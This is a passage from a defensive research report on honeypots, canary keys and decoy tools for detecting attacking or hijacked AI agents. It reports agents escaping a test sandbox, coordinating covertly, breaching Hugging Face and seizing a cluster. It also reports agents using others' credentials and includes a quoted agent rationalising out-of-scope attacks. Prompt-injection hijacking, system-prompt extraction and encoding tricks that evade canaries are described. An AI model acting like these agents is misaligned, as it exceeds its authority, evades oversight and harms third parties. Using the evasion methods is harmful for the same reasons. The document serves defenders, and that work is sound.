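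If the system mistakes a customer for an attacker and sends them to the shadow, they might place an order that the company never receives. In the tests, a harmless program that browsed the site was never marked as hostile, but it only followed links, whereas customers also log in, search and upload files.

The idea of moving an attacker to a copy is much older than AI agents. In 2005, Anagnostakis and colleagues proposed *shadow honeypots*, which are monitored copies of a service that receive traffic a detector flags as unusual. In 2014, Araujo and colleagues described *honey-patches*, which repair a known vulnerability and move anyone who tries to exploit it to a decoy that supplies false information.

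A honey-patch closes the vulnerability to everyone, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attacker who may change identity. But the defender has to know about the vulnerability first. The Gingerbread House can offer some protection before the defender has found it, so it suits the period before a repair exists.

### Traps that strike back

Some traps reach beyond the defender's systems. Mantis can take control of the machine that runs the attacking agent, and AgentTrap tries to obtain the attacker's API key, the credential that gives the agent access to its model. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a defender who controls the attacker's machine could find out who is behind an attack or end the whole campaign.

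In the latest results, AgentTrap obtained a key in only 9 of 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent. Those two programs revealed the key in all six runs with the smaller DeepSeek model and in three of six with the larger one. The Claude models recognised the attempted credential theft and refused to hand over the key. Another program, Strix, runs its tools in a sealed environment that can't reach the key, so even a model that was fooled could not have revealed it. Careful attackers can take the same precaution, so the trap is most likely to catch careless ones.

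The legal and ethical objections are more serious. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in many countries, and being attacked first is generally not a defence. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge these problems and kept their experiments on isolated machines. They present the tarpit as having wider uses, partly because it doesn't break into anything.

A counterattack may also harm an innocent party. Intruders often work through hijacked computers, so the machine running the agent could belong to a hospital or a school. The agent's API key may be stolen too, so a defender who takes it could be taking another victim's credential. Some agents also have permission to attack the network. If a company hired a security firm to test its defences and forgot about the trap, a counterattack could expose the data of the firm's other clients.

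## Guarding weights, credentials and computing clusters

AI agents encountered most of the decoys described so far in practice accounts and invented web applications. But the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, happened at a working company. The agents involved came from OpenAI, and both companies have published detailed reports on the breach.

### The breach of Hugging Face

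OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its own tests, and that this pushed agents to look for other ways to succeed. Hugging Face believes the agents broke into its systems to steal the solutions, according to its timeline of the attack, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

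In general terms, the agents escaped their isolated test environment through unknown software flaws, then used further flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online to enter Hugging Face's production systems. No human directed them. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That is just under 108 hours, so the average pace was:

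17,600 / 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

*Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that the agents ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to security benchmarks. The attack ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

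OpenAI had received warnings well before that:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and shut it down |
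| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster. Another alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident |

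### Alerts that didn't stop the attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to a system in which a language model sorts through security signals and looks for connections. The system identified an attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *Deviant Machines*. Part of the intrusion took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

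People at OpenAI did see the June alert, but they had an innocent explanation for it: an agent in a hacking test was behaving like a hacker. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

A canary credential might have helped with the first problem. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the training organisation SANS, co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). He explains that the agents' early exploration appeared as many signals, each too weak for anyone to escalate. Software had to combine these signals and estimate how serious they were. With a canary, the defender can decide in advance that any use of the credential will alert someone immediately. Cox (2026) makes this argument in *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach*, written on behalf of Tracebit, which sells canaries.

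It is less clear that a canary would have helped OpenAI. An agent told to exploit software may try every key it finds, so a canary inside the test environment could go off during normal tests. Staff who had explained away a scan could have explained away that alert too. A decoy outside the environment would be more informative. Cox suggests a fake software registry on the public internet, with a different password for each agent. If one of those passwords arrives there, the defender knows that an agent has got out and which one it was. This would still miss an agent that escapes but doesn't try to use the registry.

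### Would decoys have caught the agents?

Nobody has tested this. Cox lists 11 stages of the incident and names a Tracebit decoy for each, but he chose the decoys after both companies had published the route the agents took. His comparison shows where decoys could have been placed, but not whether the agents would have touched them or how quickly staff would have responded. Cox considers it unlikely that agents could avoid canaries in so many places, though he admits that, as a vendor, he would be inclined to think so.

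OpenAI itself has recommended decoys. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton described the incident on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They advised defenders to use honeytokens and other deception to slow attacking agents, according to Cox and to CounterCraft's *Deception Made OpenAI’s List of Countermeasures* (2026). An agent that finds a key would have to consider whether using it might set off an alarm, which would slow it down. CounterCraft sells deception products, but its account of the talk agrees with Cox's.

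The speakers' argument was therefore mainly about delay, and the agents' behaviour offers mixed support for it. On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and checked what the accounts could do before passing them on. An agent that does this would probably also test a canary, which would help defenders detect it. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, so if one agent found a fake key, many others might try it, but a warning that the key was fake would spread just as easily.

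Uncertainty also might not have made these agents cautious. SC Media quotes one that recognised an attack as outside its assignment, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that continued despite recognising this might also have continued despite uncertainty. Tracebit's warned agents did less damage, but their task was to attack an account, while OpenAI's agents were trying to solve a benchmark.

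The post-mortem advises companies to deploy deception "liberally", partly because agents can't easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones. In *Rouxii*, this was true of unaided agents, but not of those given a list of known honeypot signs.

*Agentic attacks and defensive countermeasures*, from Acalvio, another deception vendor, quotes the post-mortem's list of suitable decoys, which includes fake datasets as well as fake credentials and clusters. A dataset labelled as benchmark solutions might have attracted these agents more than any fake password, since they wanted solutions. But Hugging Face had no reason to expect thieves with that aim, and a company can't prepare decoys for every possible motive.

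Decoys have one clear advantage over hardening in a case like this: an alarm on a fake key works regardless of which flaw the intruder used to reach it. Hardening removes only the flaws that defenders know about, and these agents used unknown ones. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* cites a 2017 estimate that such a flaw stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average after someone first finds it.

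Separate canaries on each machine could also help with repairs. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, Lee writes, because code left over from the benchmark looked just like real malware. Alerts from individual machines would have shown some of the ones the agents had reached. But a machine that sent no alert could still have been compromised, so the company might have had to rebuild most of them anyway.

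The incident also shows the danger of striking back, because the agents attacked Hugging Face from a hijacked computer that another company's customer was renting.

### Decoys along an intruder's route

An intruder looking for a model's weights may pass through several systems before reaching them. Each holds something worth stealing, and each also has automated jobs that could touch a decoy by accident:

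| Place | Suitable decoy | What sets it off | Routine work that might touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | A canary key in a settings file | Someone tries the key | Scanners that test any key they find |
| Build pipeline (automated jobs that turn code into working software) | A canary key among the job's passwords | Someone tries the key | Checks that every stored key still works |
| Container | A different canary key in each container | Someone tries the key | Programs that automatically use any key they find in their settings |
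| Secret store (a protected database of passwords and keys) | An entry that no program needs | Someone reads the entry | Backups, security audits and jobs that replace old passwords |
| Weight storage | A fake weight file | Someone opens or copies the file | Backups and checks for damaged files |
| Model registry (a catalogue from which staff and programs fetch models) | An entry for a model that nobody uses | Someone downloads the model | Jobs that scan, convert or test every model |

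Backups can copy the first three decoys without causing an alarm, but any job that reads a whole collection will trigger the other three.

A defender can learn how far an intruder has got by placing canary keys at different levels of the same machine. Several containers usually share one machine, and an intruder who breaks out of a container may gain control of all of them. Cox proposes one canary key in each container and another that only the machine's administrator can read. If someone uses the second key, the intruder probably controls the whole machine, and the defender has to respond much more broadly.

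Grafana Labs has deployed tens of thousands of tokens. It gives keys ordinary names such as "AWS_API_CREDS", since a name containing "canary" would reveal the trap. It recommends that defenders respond to an alarm by keeping the old token for the investigation and planting a new one under a different name, because the thief may use the old one again or sell it. It also warns that if the monitoring system fails or an intruder takes it over, the defender can no longer see when any of the tokens are used.

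Accidental alarms matter more on a computing cluster than in an office because so much of the work is automated. Suppose a cluster runs 5,000 jobs a day and one in a thousand opens a decoy by mistake. That makes five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If there is one real intrusion in that year and it touches a decoy, the share of alarms that are real is:

1 / (1 + 1,825) ≈ 0.05%

This is as bad as the ordinary intrusion detector described earlier. A few jobs usually cause most of the false alarms, so the defender can change them to skip the decoys. If accidental contact falls to one job in a million, the cluster produces fewer than two false alarms a year, and about 35% of alarms are real. But skipping the decoys requires a list of them, and an intruder could use that list too. A safer rule would let the backup account read the decoy at its usual hour and raise an alarm if anyone else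 reads it or if it is read at any other time.

A laboratory's research ideas are harder to surround with decoys than its weights. RAND lists 44 ways to steal these ideas, which can sit in notebooks, chat logs, draft papers and abandoned code on many computers. Forgotten training checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, can also reveal them. Fake research notes and checkpoints would be natural bait, but researchers value openness and browse each other's work, so more colleagues than thieves could end up opening a fake document with an exciting title.

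### Fake weight files

A fake weight file requires little more than storage space. The defender fills a large file with random numbers or an old model's weights and gives it the name of an unreleased model. The storage system is set to raise an alarm when anyone opens the file, but not when someone only sees its name in a list. An intruder who already knows which file the company's service uses can copy that file and ignore the decoy.

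NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a canary that works after the model file has left the company. When someone loads the model, code inside the file contacts an alerting service run by Thinkst, and the model otherwise works normally. This relies on Pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. Attackers can use the same feature to hide malware in models, so NVIDIA prefers safer formats such as safetensors. If a laboratory stores its real weights in a safer format, a lone Pickle file would look suspicious. A thief who loads the model on a computer without an internet connection does not trigger the alert, and any alert comes after the theft.

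NVIDIA writes that these decoys need no maintenance, but a file named after the current model would soon stop looking valuable. The article reports no results from real use.

An alarm on reading the file comes earlier, but it may still be too late. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes two bytes, so the weights occupy 2,000 gigabytes. If the intruder can send out one gigabyte a second, copying them takes:

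2,000 GB / 1 GB per second = 2,000 seconds ≈ 33 minutes

If the storage holds the real file and one decoy of the same size, an intruder who copies both in random order will start with the decoy half the time. The alarm then gives the defender 33 minutes before the intruder begins copying the real weights. Otherwise, the alarm goes off just as the intruder has finished copying the real weights. With d decoys, the chance of starting with one is d / (d + 1), so nine decoys would raise it to 90%. They would also occupy 18,000 gigabytes, and an intruder who had seen the real file's name would still know where to start.

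Slow alerts make the problem worse. If the storage system's alerts took half an hour, as they can for Thinkst's free AWS keys, an intruder who started with the decoy would have almost finished copying it by the time the alert arrived.

Limiting how fast data can leave the network helps much more. At 0.05 gigabytes a second, copying the real file would take about 11 hours, and a half-hour delay would hardly matter. A company that watches its outgoing traffic might notice such a long transfer without any decoy, but the decoy would help catch someone who is still browsing.

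Once an intruder has copied both the real and the fake weights, the fakes offer very little protection beyond the time it takes to identify them. The thief can run each model and discard those that produce nonsense. A decoy made from an old model's weights would pass that test, but comparing its answers with those of the company's public service would probably expose it.

### Thieves who want computing time

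Some intruders steal cloud keys only to run AI models at the victim's expense, a practice called *LLMjacking*. Canary keys catch these intruders more easily than they catch weight thieves, because LLMjackers must use a stolen key to benefit from it. An intruder who reaches the weights through a software flaw may never need a key.

CyberDesserts reported a decoy AI deployment in which strangers quickly tested the planted keys, which confirms that such keys attract attention. The tests don't show what the strangers wanted, because cloud keys also give access to data and a canary key can't be used to run up a bill. To learn their purpose, a defender would need a more realistic decoy that offers a working model under a strict spending limit. The defender would then have to pay for strangers' use of the model and monitor what they did with it.

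### What AI laboratories have disclosed

AI laboratories have said little in public about their own decoys. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its more dangerous models require, Anthropic said it expected its monitoring to include "laying traps for potential attackers". When it first applied these protections in May 2025, the company reported that it used deception technology such as honeypots to identify threats. It didn't publish how many honeypots it had, where they were or whether they had caught anyone.

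The standard aimed to protect weights against most attackers, including criminals and ordinary insiders, but not against states that target Anthropic specifically. In the same report, Anthropic put more emphasis on limiting outgoing data and requiring a second person to approve sensitive access. That seems the right priority, because these measures can prevent a theft, while a honeypot would only reveal it. Anthropic says the policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so the 2025 documents may not describe the company's current defences.

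OpenAI announced its own decoys after the Hugging Face breach. Its plan for the research network adds "deception-based tripwires" and automated probes that regularly check whether security controls work. If OpenAI also uses the probes on the tripwires, they could detect any that have silently broken. OpenAI hasn't said what the tripwires are or where it will put them. Most of the plan concerns hardening, such as stronger isolation for risky tests and fewer routes to the internet.

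OpenAI expects more from software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct than from the tripwires. It estimates that the current version of this software would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but gives no such estimate for the tripwires. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false or pause the work. At the average pace of the July attack, agents could take about 160 actions in that hour.

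Only the company running the agents can normally use this method. Hugging Face couldn't read the reasoning of the agents attacking it and didn't know whose they were, so it had to rely on what they did inside its systems. Decoys are therefore likely to be more useful to the victims of such an attack than to the company running the agents.

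## Tripwires inside deployed agents

A company that runs an AI agent chooses the agent's tools, instructions and files, so it can plant decoys among them to detect whether an outsider has taken control of the agent through prompt injection. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a paper on agents that use supercomputers, points out that account checks may show only permitted commands issued with valid credentials, because a hijacked agent's logins are still genuine.

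### One hijacking, step by step

Suppose an employee asks their company's AI agent to find a hotel for a conference. The agent can search the web, read the employee's files and send email. One hotel's page contains hidden instructions for AI agents to collect passwords and send them to an outside address. The model receives the page and the employee's request as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instructions as if the employee had written them.

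The model can act only by writing a *tool call*, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software then runs the tool, so the company can check each call first. The company has added a fake tool named "export_all_user_data" to the agent's list of tools and a fake database password to the files. If the agent calls the fake tool, the software raises an alarm and returns an error. If the agent puts the fake password in an email, a program that compares outgoing values with a list of fakes stops the message.

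An agent doesn't need the decoy tool or the decoy password to find a hotel. The log also shows which page the agent read just before touching either one, so staff can check whether other agents have read that page. But if the hidden text had told the agent to email a particular real file, the agent might not have touched a decoy.

### AgentShield's three layers

Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested a defence of this kind with three layers. The first layer gives the agent three fake tools, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", and the second plants five fake credentials in its environment. The third is an *allowlist*, a list of approved values. For example, the agent may send money only to known accounts and email only to approved domains.

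The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, messaging, travel and office work and hides attacks in the data an agent reads. Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. They ran 128 of them in all four settings, which made 512 runs for each model:

| Model | Attacks that raised an alarm | Times a fake tool raised it | Times the allowlist raised it |
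|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The percentages are low mainly because the models ignored most attacks, which left nothing to detect. In the other columns, which matter more for judging deception, fake tools account for only 82 of the 540 alarms (15%). The rest came from the allowlist, an ordinary restriction that would work just as well without decoys. The fake credentials caught some attacks written specifically to steal credentials, but they caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to browse the files that held them.

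Among attacks that the agent obeyed, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 (90.7%) with GPT-4o-mini and all 125 with GPT-5-mini. The second figure is hard to interpret because the same paper reports elsewhere that no attack on an undefended GPT-5-mini succeeded in 512 runs. It also reports that 10% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, which would be about 51 runs, not 129. The paper apparently uses more than one definition of success. If one of them counts any call with a forbidden value as a success, the allowlist would catch nearly all such attacks by definition.

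Rassul and Rashid used the other 48 attacks to imitate attackers who know about the defence. Some knew only that a defence existed, some knew the names of the fake tools, and some knew all three layers. Each attack ran three times in three languages. AgentShield caught all 43 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 8%. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5-mini. AgentShield missed 5 of the 17 successful attacks against Llama and 2 of the 24 against DeepSeek. Llama had added spaces to a bank account number, so it no longer matched the list exactly, and DeepSeek had put stolen credentials in a password field that AgentShield didn't check.

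The agents called fake tools 87 times in this test, and Rassul and Rashid conclude that warning an agent about a trap doesn't reliably keep it away. But that total covers all the attacks in the test, and one of their published examples tells the agent to run a fake tool by name. Some of the calls may therefore show an agent obeying the attacker rather than ignoring a warning.

The language results are more encouraging. With GPT-4o-mini, 45.3% of English attacks and 34.4% of Kurdish ones set off alarms, but for the other models the difference was about three points or less. The larger gap may only mean that GPT-4o-mini obeyed fewer Kurdish attacks. AgentShield examines tool calls, which look the same whatever language the attacker used. Programs that examine the text did much worse. One flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text as an attack, and another caught only about 1% of attacks in any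 language.

To measure false alarms, Rassul and Rashid had GPT-4o-mini do AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five times each. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm, and they calculate that the true rate is at most 0.79%. The calculation treats every run as independent, although five attempts at the same task are likely to be similar. Counting only the 97 tasks would raise the limit to about 4%.

AgentShield can't catch an attacker who stays within approved tools and values, for example by having the agent send private information to an approved contact.

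### Fake keys in the context window

Many agents hold real keys alongside web pages from strangers in their *context window*, the text a model can see at one time. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) add fake keys to this text and search the agent's replies for them.

To make a fake, Chauhan and Revankar's program counts how often each character follows each other character in real keys of the same format. If "7" comes after "A" 30% of the time in real keys, the program writes "7" after "A" about 30% of the time. It also adds a small random amount to every count, so that no single real key has much influence on the result. This technique, *differential privacy*, limits what the generator could reveal about the real keys but doesn't make the fakes convincing. Chauhan and Revankar separately used statistical tests and a small neural network to check whether the fakes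 could be told apart from real keys.

The detector scores each reply, and any score above a threshold raises an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses the scores of replies known to be harmless. Suppose a company has 999 such replies and will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and puts the threshold at the 990th. A new harmless reply is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps before, between and after the old scores. Only 10 of those gaps are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. The calculation holds only while new replies resemble the old ones, so it may fail when the agent starts a different kind of work.

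As with stolen credentials, the chance of an alarm depends on the proportion of fakes, but here the detector may also miss one. Let m be the number of real keys, k the number of fakes, and β the chance that the detector misses a fake in a reply. If the attacker obtains one key at random:

Chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real key, four fakes and a β of 1%, this is 4/5 × 0.99, or about 79%. An attacker can avoid picking a fake by asking for the key that opens the customer database, if anything in the text shows which one that is. It is safest to keep real keys in the software that runs the tools and out of the model's text. Then m is zero, and any key the agent reveals is a fake.

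Chauhan and Revankar tested their detector alone and with two other monitors. One adds up small signs of a leak over a whole conversation. The other reads the model's internal activity before it writes anything, which is possible only for someone with direct access to the model. On single-message attacks from public benchmarks, the results were:

| Monitors | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
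| Search for fake keys only | 30% | 0% |
| Fake keys and running total | 71% | 0.8% |
| Internal activity only | 88% | 1.5% |
| All three | 94% | 1.8% |

On its own, the search for fake keys caught 99% of leaks in a small set of scenarios where one fake key appeared in the reply. It can't catch an attack that never brings a fake key into the reply, and it can miss a fake key that has been encoded. An attacker can also extract a key a few characters at a time. In 50 invented conversations where this happened, fake keys exposed only 6% of the thefts, while the running total exposed 90%. An attacker could reset that total by starting a new conversation.

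The prototype also checks only the agent's replies, so it would have missed the hotel attack, in which the agent put a password into a call to its email tool. Chauhan and Revankar consider this a severe weakness and recommend checking tool calls the same way, as AgentShield does.

### Canary strings in system prompts

Developers have long used a simpler canary to protect the *system prompt*, the standing instructions they give a model. They add a random string to the instructions, and a program searches every reply for it. If the string appears, someone has probably gotten the model to reveal its instructions.

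Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this canary feature in two free programs, Vigil and Rebuff. They used 11,000 prompts that reliably made GPT-3.5 reveal its instructions. Vigil's canary detected none of the leaks, and Rebuff's detected at most 1% of the attacks of each type. The model usually repeated the instructions without the random string, apparently because it didn't treat the string as part of them. Vigil also enclosed its string in symbols that resemble code comment markers.

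Gakh and Bahsi then had Rebuff tell the model that the string was a secret and to reveal it only if someone asked for the model's instructions. Detection rose to between 41% and 94%, depending on the type of attack. The improvement relies on the model revealing the string when an attacker asks, which a better-behaved model might refuse to do.

Even a string that the model always repeats is easy to disguise. Suppose the canary is "a7f3". If the attacker asks for the instructions in Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, the canary on its own becomes "YTdmMw==". If the attacker asks for them backwards, it becomes "3f7a". A search for "a7f3" finds neither, and the attacker can easily reverse both changes. A paraphrase may omit the string while still revealing what the instructions say. The defender can decode Base64 before searching but can't prepare for every transformation a model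 can perform.

These canaries also cover only part of the problem, because an agent can send a stranger money without repeating its instructions, and the string would then never appear.

### When honest agents take the bait

All these alarms depend on Spitzner's assumption that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch a decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) applies this assumption to agents without reservation. Munirathinam's free program, prompt-shield, can plant fake tools with names such as "admin_shell". He claims 100% precision for them, arguing that no harmless request leads to such a tool. His evidence is 20 unit tests, which show that the code works but not how honest agents behave. The program can also raise an alarm when a text mentions a fake tool's name, so an employee might set it off by asking the agent to summarise prompt-shield's manual.

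Ghifiardi found a counterexample in his fourth study, in November 2026. He had several attacking agents use his test service at the same time as one legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its instructions. In one run, the legitimate agent opened the debugging page, used the planted key it found there instead of the correct one, and lost its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, while three of the five attackers used it. Two runs with small models can't show how often this happens, but the first shows that an agent may take bait even when it already has what it needs.

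Larger models have also used credentials that weren't theirs. The American Bazaar reported that in tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used another person's GitHub token in one case and a Slack token it had found in another. Anthropic reported that the model was more prone than its predecessor to overstep in this way when operating a computer. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same behaviour with no attacker involved. In its example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for useful details.

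Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers one week in June 2026 and examines what the company's security software blocked AI coding agents from doing on ordinary Windows computers. Attempts to reach stored credentials made up 56.2% of the total, counted by machine, though this figure doesn't measure what share of all agents make such attempts. In one case, Claude Code listed everything in Windows' store of saved passwords. None of the credentials were decoys, but a decoy among them could have caused a false alarm.

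Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the company wants to detect. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts it as a violation when an agent uses a colleague's token, even if the token was in a shared folder and the colleague would have agreed. By that standard, the alarm correctly detects that the agent exceeded its authority, even though no one hijacked it.

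### What a small error rate does

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day. Outsiders hijack one of them, and decoys catch 90% of hijackings. If 0.1% of the honest sessions touch a decoy:

False alarms a day = 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

Share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / (0.9 + 10) ≈ 8%

The result changes greatly with the rate of benign touches:

| Honest sessions that touch a decoy | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
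|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% |

AgentShield's 485 clean runs are too few to show which row is right, though they make the first unlikely. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need about 30,000 honest sessions in a row without an alarm. The company in the example could collect those in three days by running the decoys with no automatic response.

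A person can easily read ten false alarms a day. But these alarms do much more harm if each one automatically disconnects an agent, because the company then interrupts ten legitimate sessions for every hijacking it stops.

### Reducing benign touches

Some decoys cause false alarms because of how agents start up. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a settings file lists the servers to use. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds a fake server to this file to catch intruders who read it. The owner's agent also reads the file, so it would contact the fake server in every session unless the owner disables that entry. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) offers a similar decoy. For companies that already use MCP, it recommends leaving the entry disabled and raising an alarm only when someone calls one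 of the fake tools, since a connection alone gives little evidence of intent.

Disabling a decoy server's entry may not keep an honest agent away from it. Thinkst found that when company policy had switched off MCP, a coding agent read the settings file and wrote its own commands to contact the server. Thinkst presents this as an advantage because the decoy still works, but an honest agent can get around the setting in the same way.

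Naming fake tools involves a similar compromise. Rassul and Rashid chose obviously malicious names so that honest agents would avoid them. Zeltser recommends names that sound like real internal services, such as "secrets_vault_read", because attackers avoid obvious bait. A plausible name should catch more attackers, but an honest agent looking for a password might also choose it. Placement is difficult for the same reason. Ghifiardi's bait worked best where an attacker had to look, but an honest agent doing related work may have to look there too.

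Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI agent or MCP client connecting somewhere* (2026) says that a company's approved agents will eventually touch a canary. Tracebit's product steers them away from canaries and labels each alert to show whether an approved agent caused it. This helps staff find unauthorised agents, but it is less suitable for detecting prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still an approved one. If staff learn to ignore alerts labelled as coming from approved agents, they will also ignore the alerts that hijacked agents trigger.

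Narrower permissions are a better remedy. An agent that can open only the files its task requires won't open a decoy elsewhere by accident, and an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to steal real secrets there either. *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests learning from agents' harmless contact with decoys, since it shows which files an agent can reach but shouldn't. The Hacker News (2026), reporting on the Sophos data, similarly advises companies to relax rules that harmless agent activity triggers but to keep alarms on credentials.

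A company can also check what the agent read before the alarm, because prompt injection requires the agent to have read something an outsider could write. If only one honest session in five includes such material, and those sessions are no more likely than others to touch a decoy, ignoring alarms from all other sessions would cut the ten daily false alarms to two. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 8% to about 31%. The company would need an accurate record of which emails, pages and files outsiders can change.

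The remaining false alarms do less damage if the response is easy to undo. One example is Ghifiardi's 15-minute block, which affects only the agent that used the bait. A company could instead hold the agent's outgoing messages and payments until a person reviews the session. That would protect the company during a real hijacking and only delay the agent if the alarm was false.

### The effect on honest agents' work

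Decoys could make honest agents worse at their jobs even when no alarm goes off. Fake tools lengthen the list a model chooses from, and an agent that tries a fake key instead of the real one wastes time at best. The legitimate agent in Ghifiardi's experiment lost access to the service it was meant to use.

The larger studies provide little evidence about whether traps make agents worse at their normal work. AgentShield adds less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call and raised no false alarms, but neither result shows whether agents completed as many tasks with the traps as without them. Chauhan and Revankar give fake keys a perfect score for usefulness in their test of long conversations. However, the usefulness scores seem to fall only when a monitor wrongly blocks something, so they wouldn't show whether an agent had become slower or more confused.

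Telling an honest agent which tools and keys are fake might prevent some mistakes, but an outsider might extract that list from the agent's instructions, as in Gakh and Bahsi's attacks. A company can test whether its agent needs the warning by comparing how many of the same tasks it completes with and without decoys.

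## Decoys in a model's answers and training data

Jailbreakers and companies that copy a model may see only its answers, so a developer who wants to deceive them must do so through those answers.

### Useless replies instead of refusals

An attacker learns from a refusal that one wording has failed and another is worth trying. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving suspected attackers replies that look like progress but contain nothing usable. It mainly targets jailbreaks that build up over several messages, such as one that starts with transparency in government and ends with a request for a defamatory article about an American president.

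The system uses four language-model agents. The Threat Interceptor adds a short delay and answers vaguely. The Misdirection Controller writes long, technical-sounding replies that suggest the jailbreak is about to succeed. The System Harmonizer reviews these replies and adjusts how strongly the system misleads the attacker, and the Forensic Tracker writes a report on the attacker's methods. Harmless questions should get a normal answer.

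Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 prepared attacks of 3 to 10 messages each, against four defences that add safety instructions to the prompt. Language models scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). An attack succeeded if any reply scored 4 or more, and the attacker counted as misled if any reply scored exactly 2. Adding up the published results for the seven types of attack gives these totals out of 100:

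| Model | Successful attacks: HoneyTrap | Successful attacks: best other defence | Misled: HoneyTrap | Misled: best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6 | 9 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 | 59 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12 | 23 | 54 | 28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 | 67 | 30 |

On the two GPT models, HoneyTrap stopped only two or three more attacks than the best alternative, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's averages show a wider gap, but those for the other defences don't match its detailed results.

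The "misled" columns describe only the replies, because the attacks came from a prepared set and there was no attacker to fool. One conversation can count as both misled and successful. The measure of wasted resources is the average number of tokens in a conversation. The Misdirection Controller's instructions specify "excessively detailed" replies, so long answers raise the score even if an attacker would skim them, and the defender also pays to generate them. The paper reports the increase in the attacker's costs as 149% in one place and 19.8 times in another.

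To test ordinary use, Li and colleagues ran 100 harmless conversations and report average quality scores between 7.06 and 8.39, depending on the model. They give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap, so we can't tell from this test whether the defence made the answers worse. In one worrying example, a user asked whether people should learn from past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions, and the system put the probability of malice at 55%, though a history student might ask the same thing.

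Li and colleagues also tried what they call adaptive attacks, and 2% to 17% of them succeeded. These were single prompts written in advance, without knowledge of HoneyTrap. An attacker who knew about HoneyTrap could compare the replies with another model's, or start again from a new account once the answers turned vague.

*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) describes a milder design. It removes the usable details from a risky answer but keeps the rest, so an innocent user still gets something relevant. It also asks follow-up questions to find out what the user wants.

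### Fake successes for automated jailbreaks

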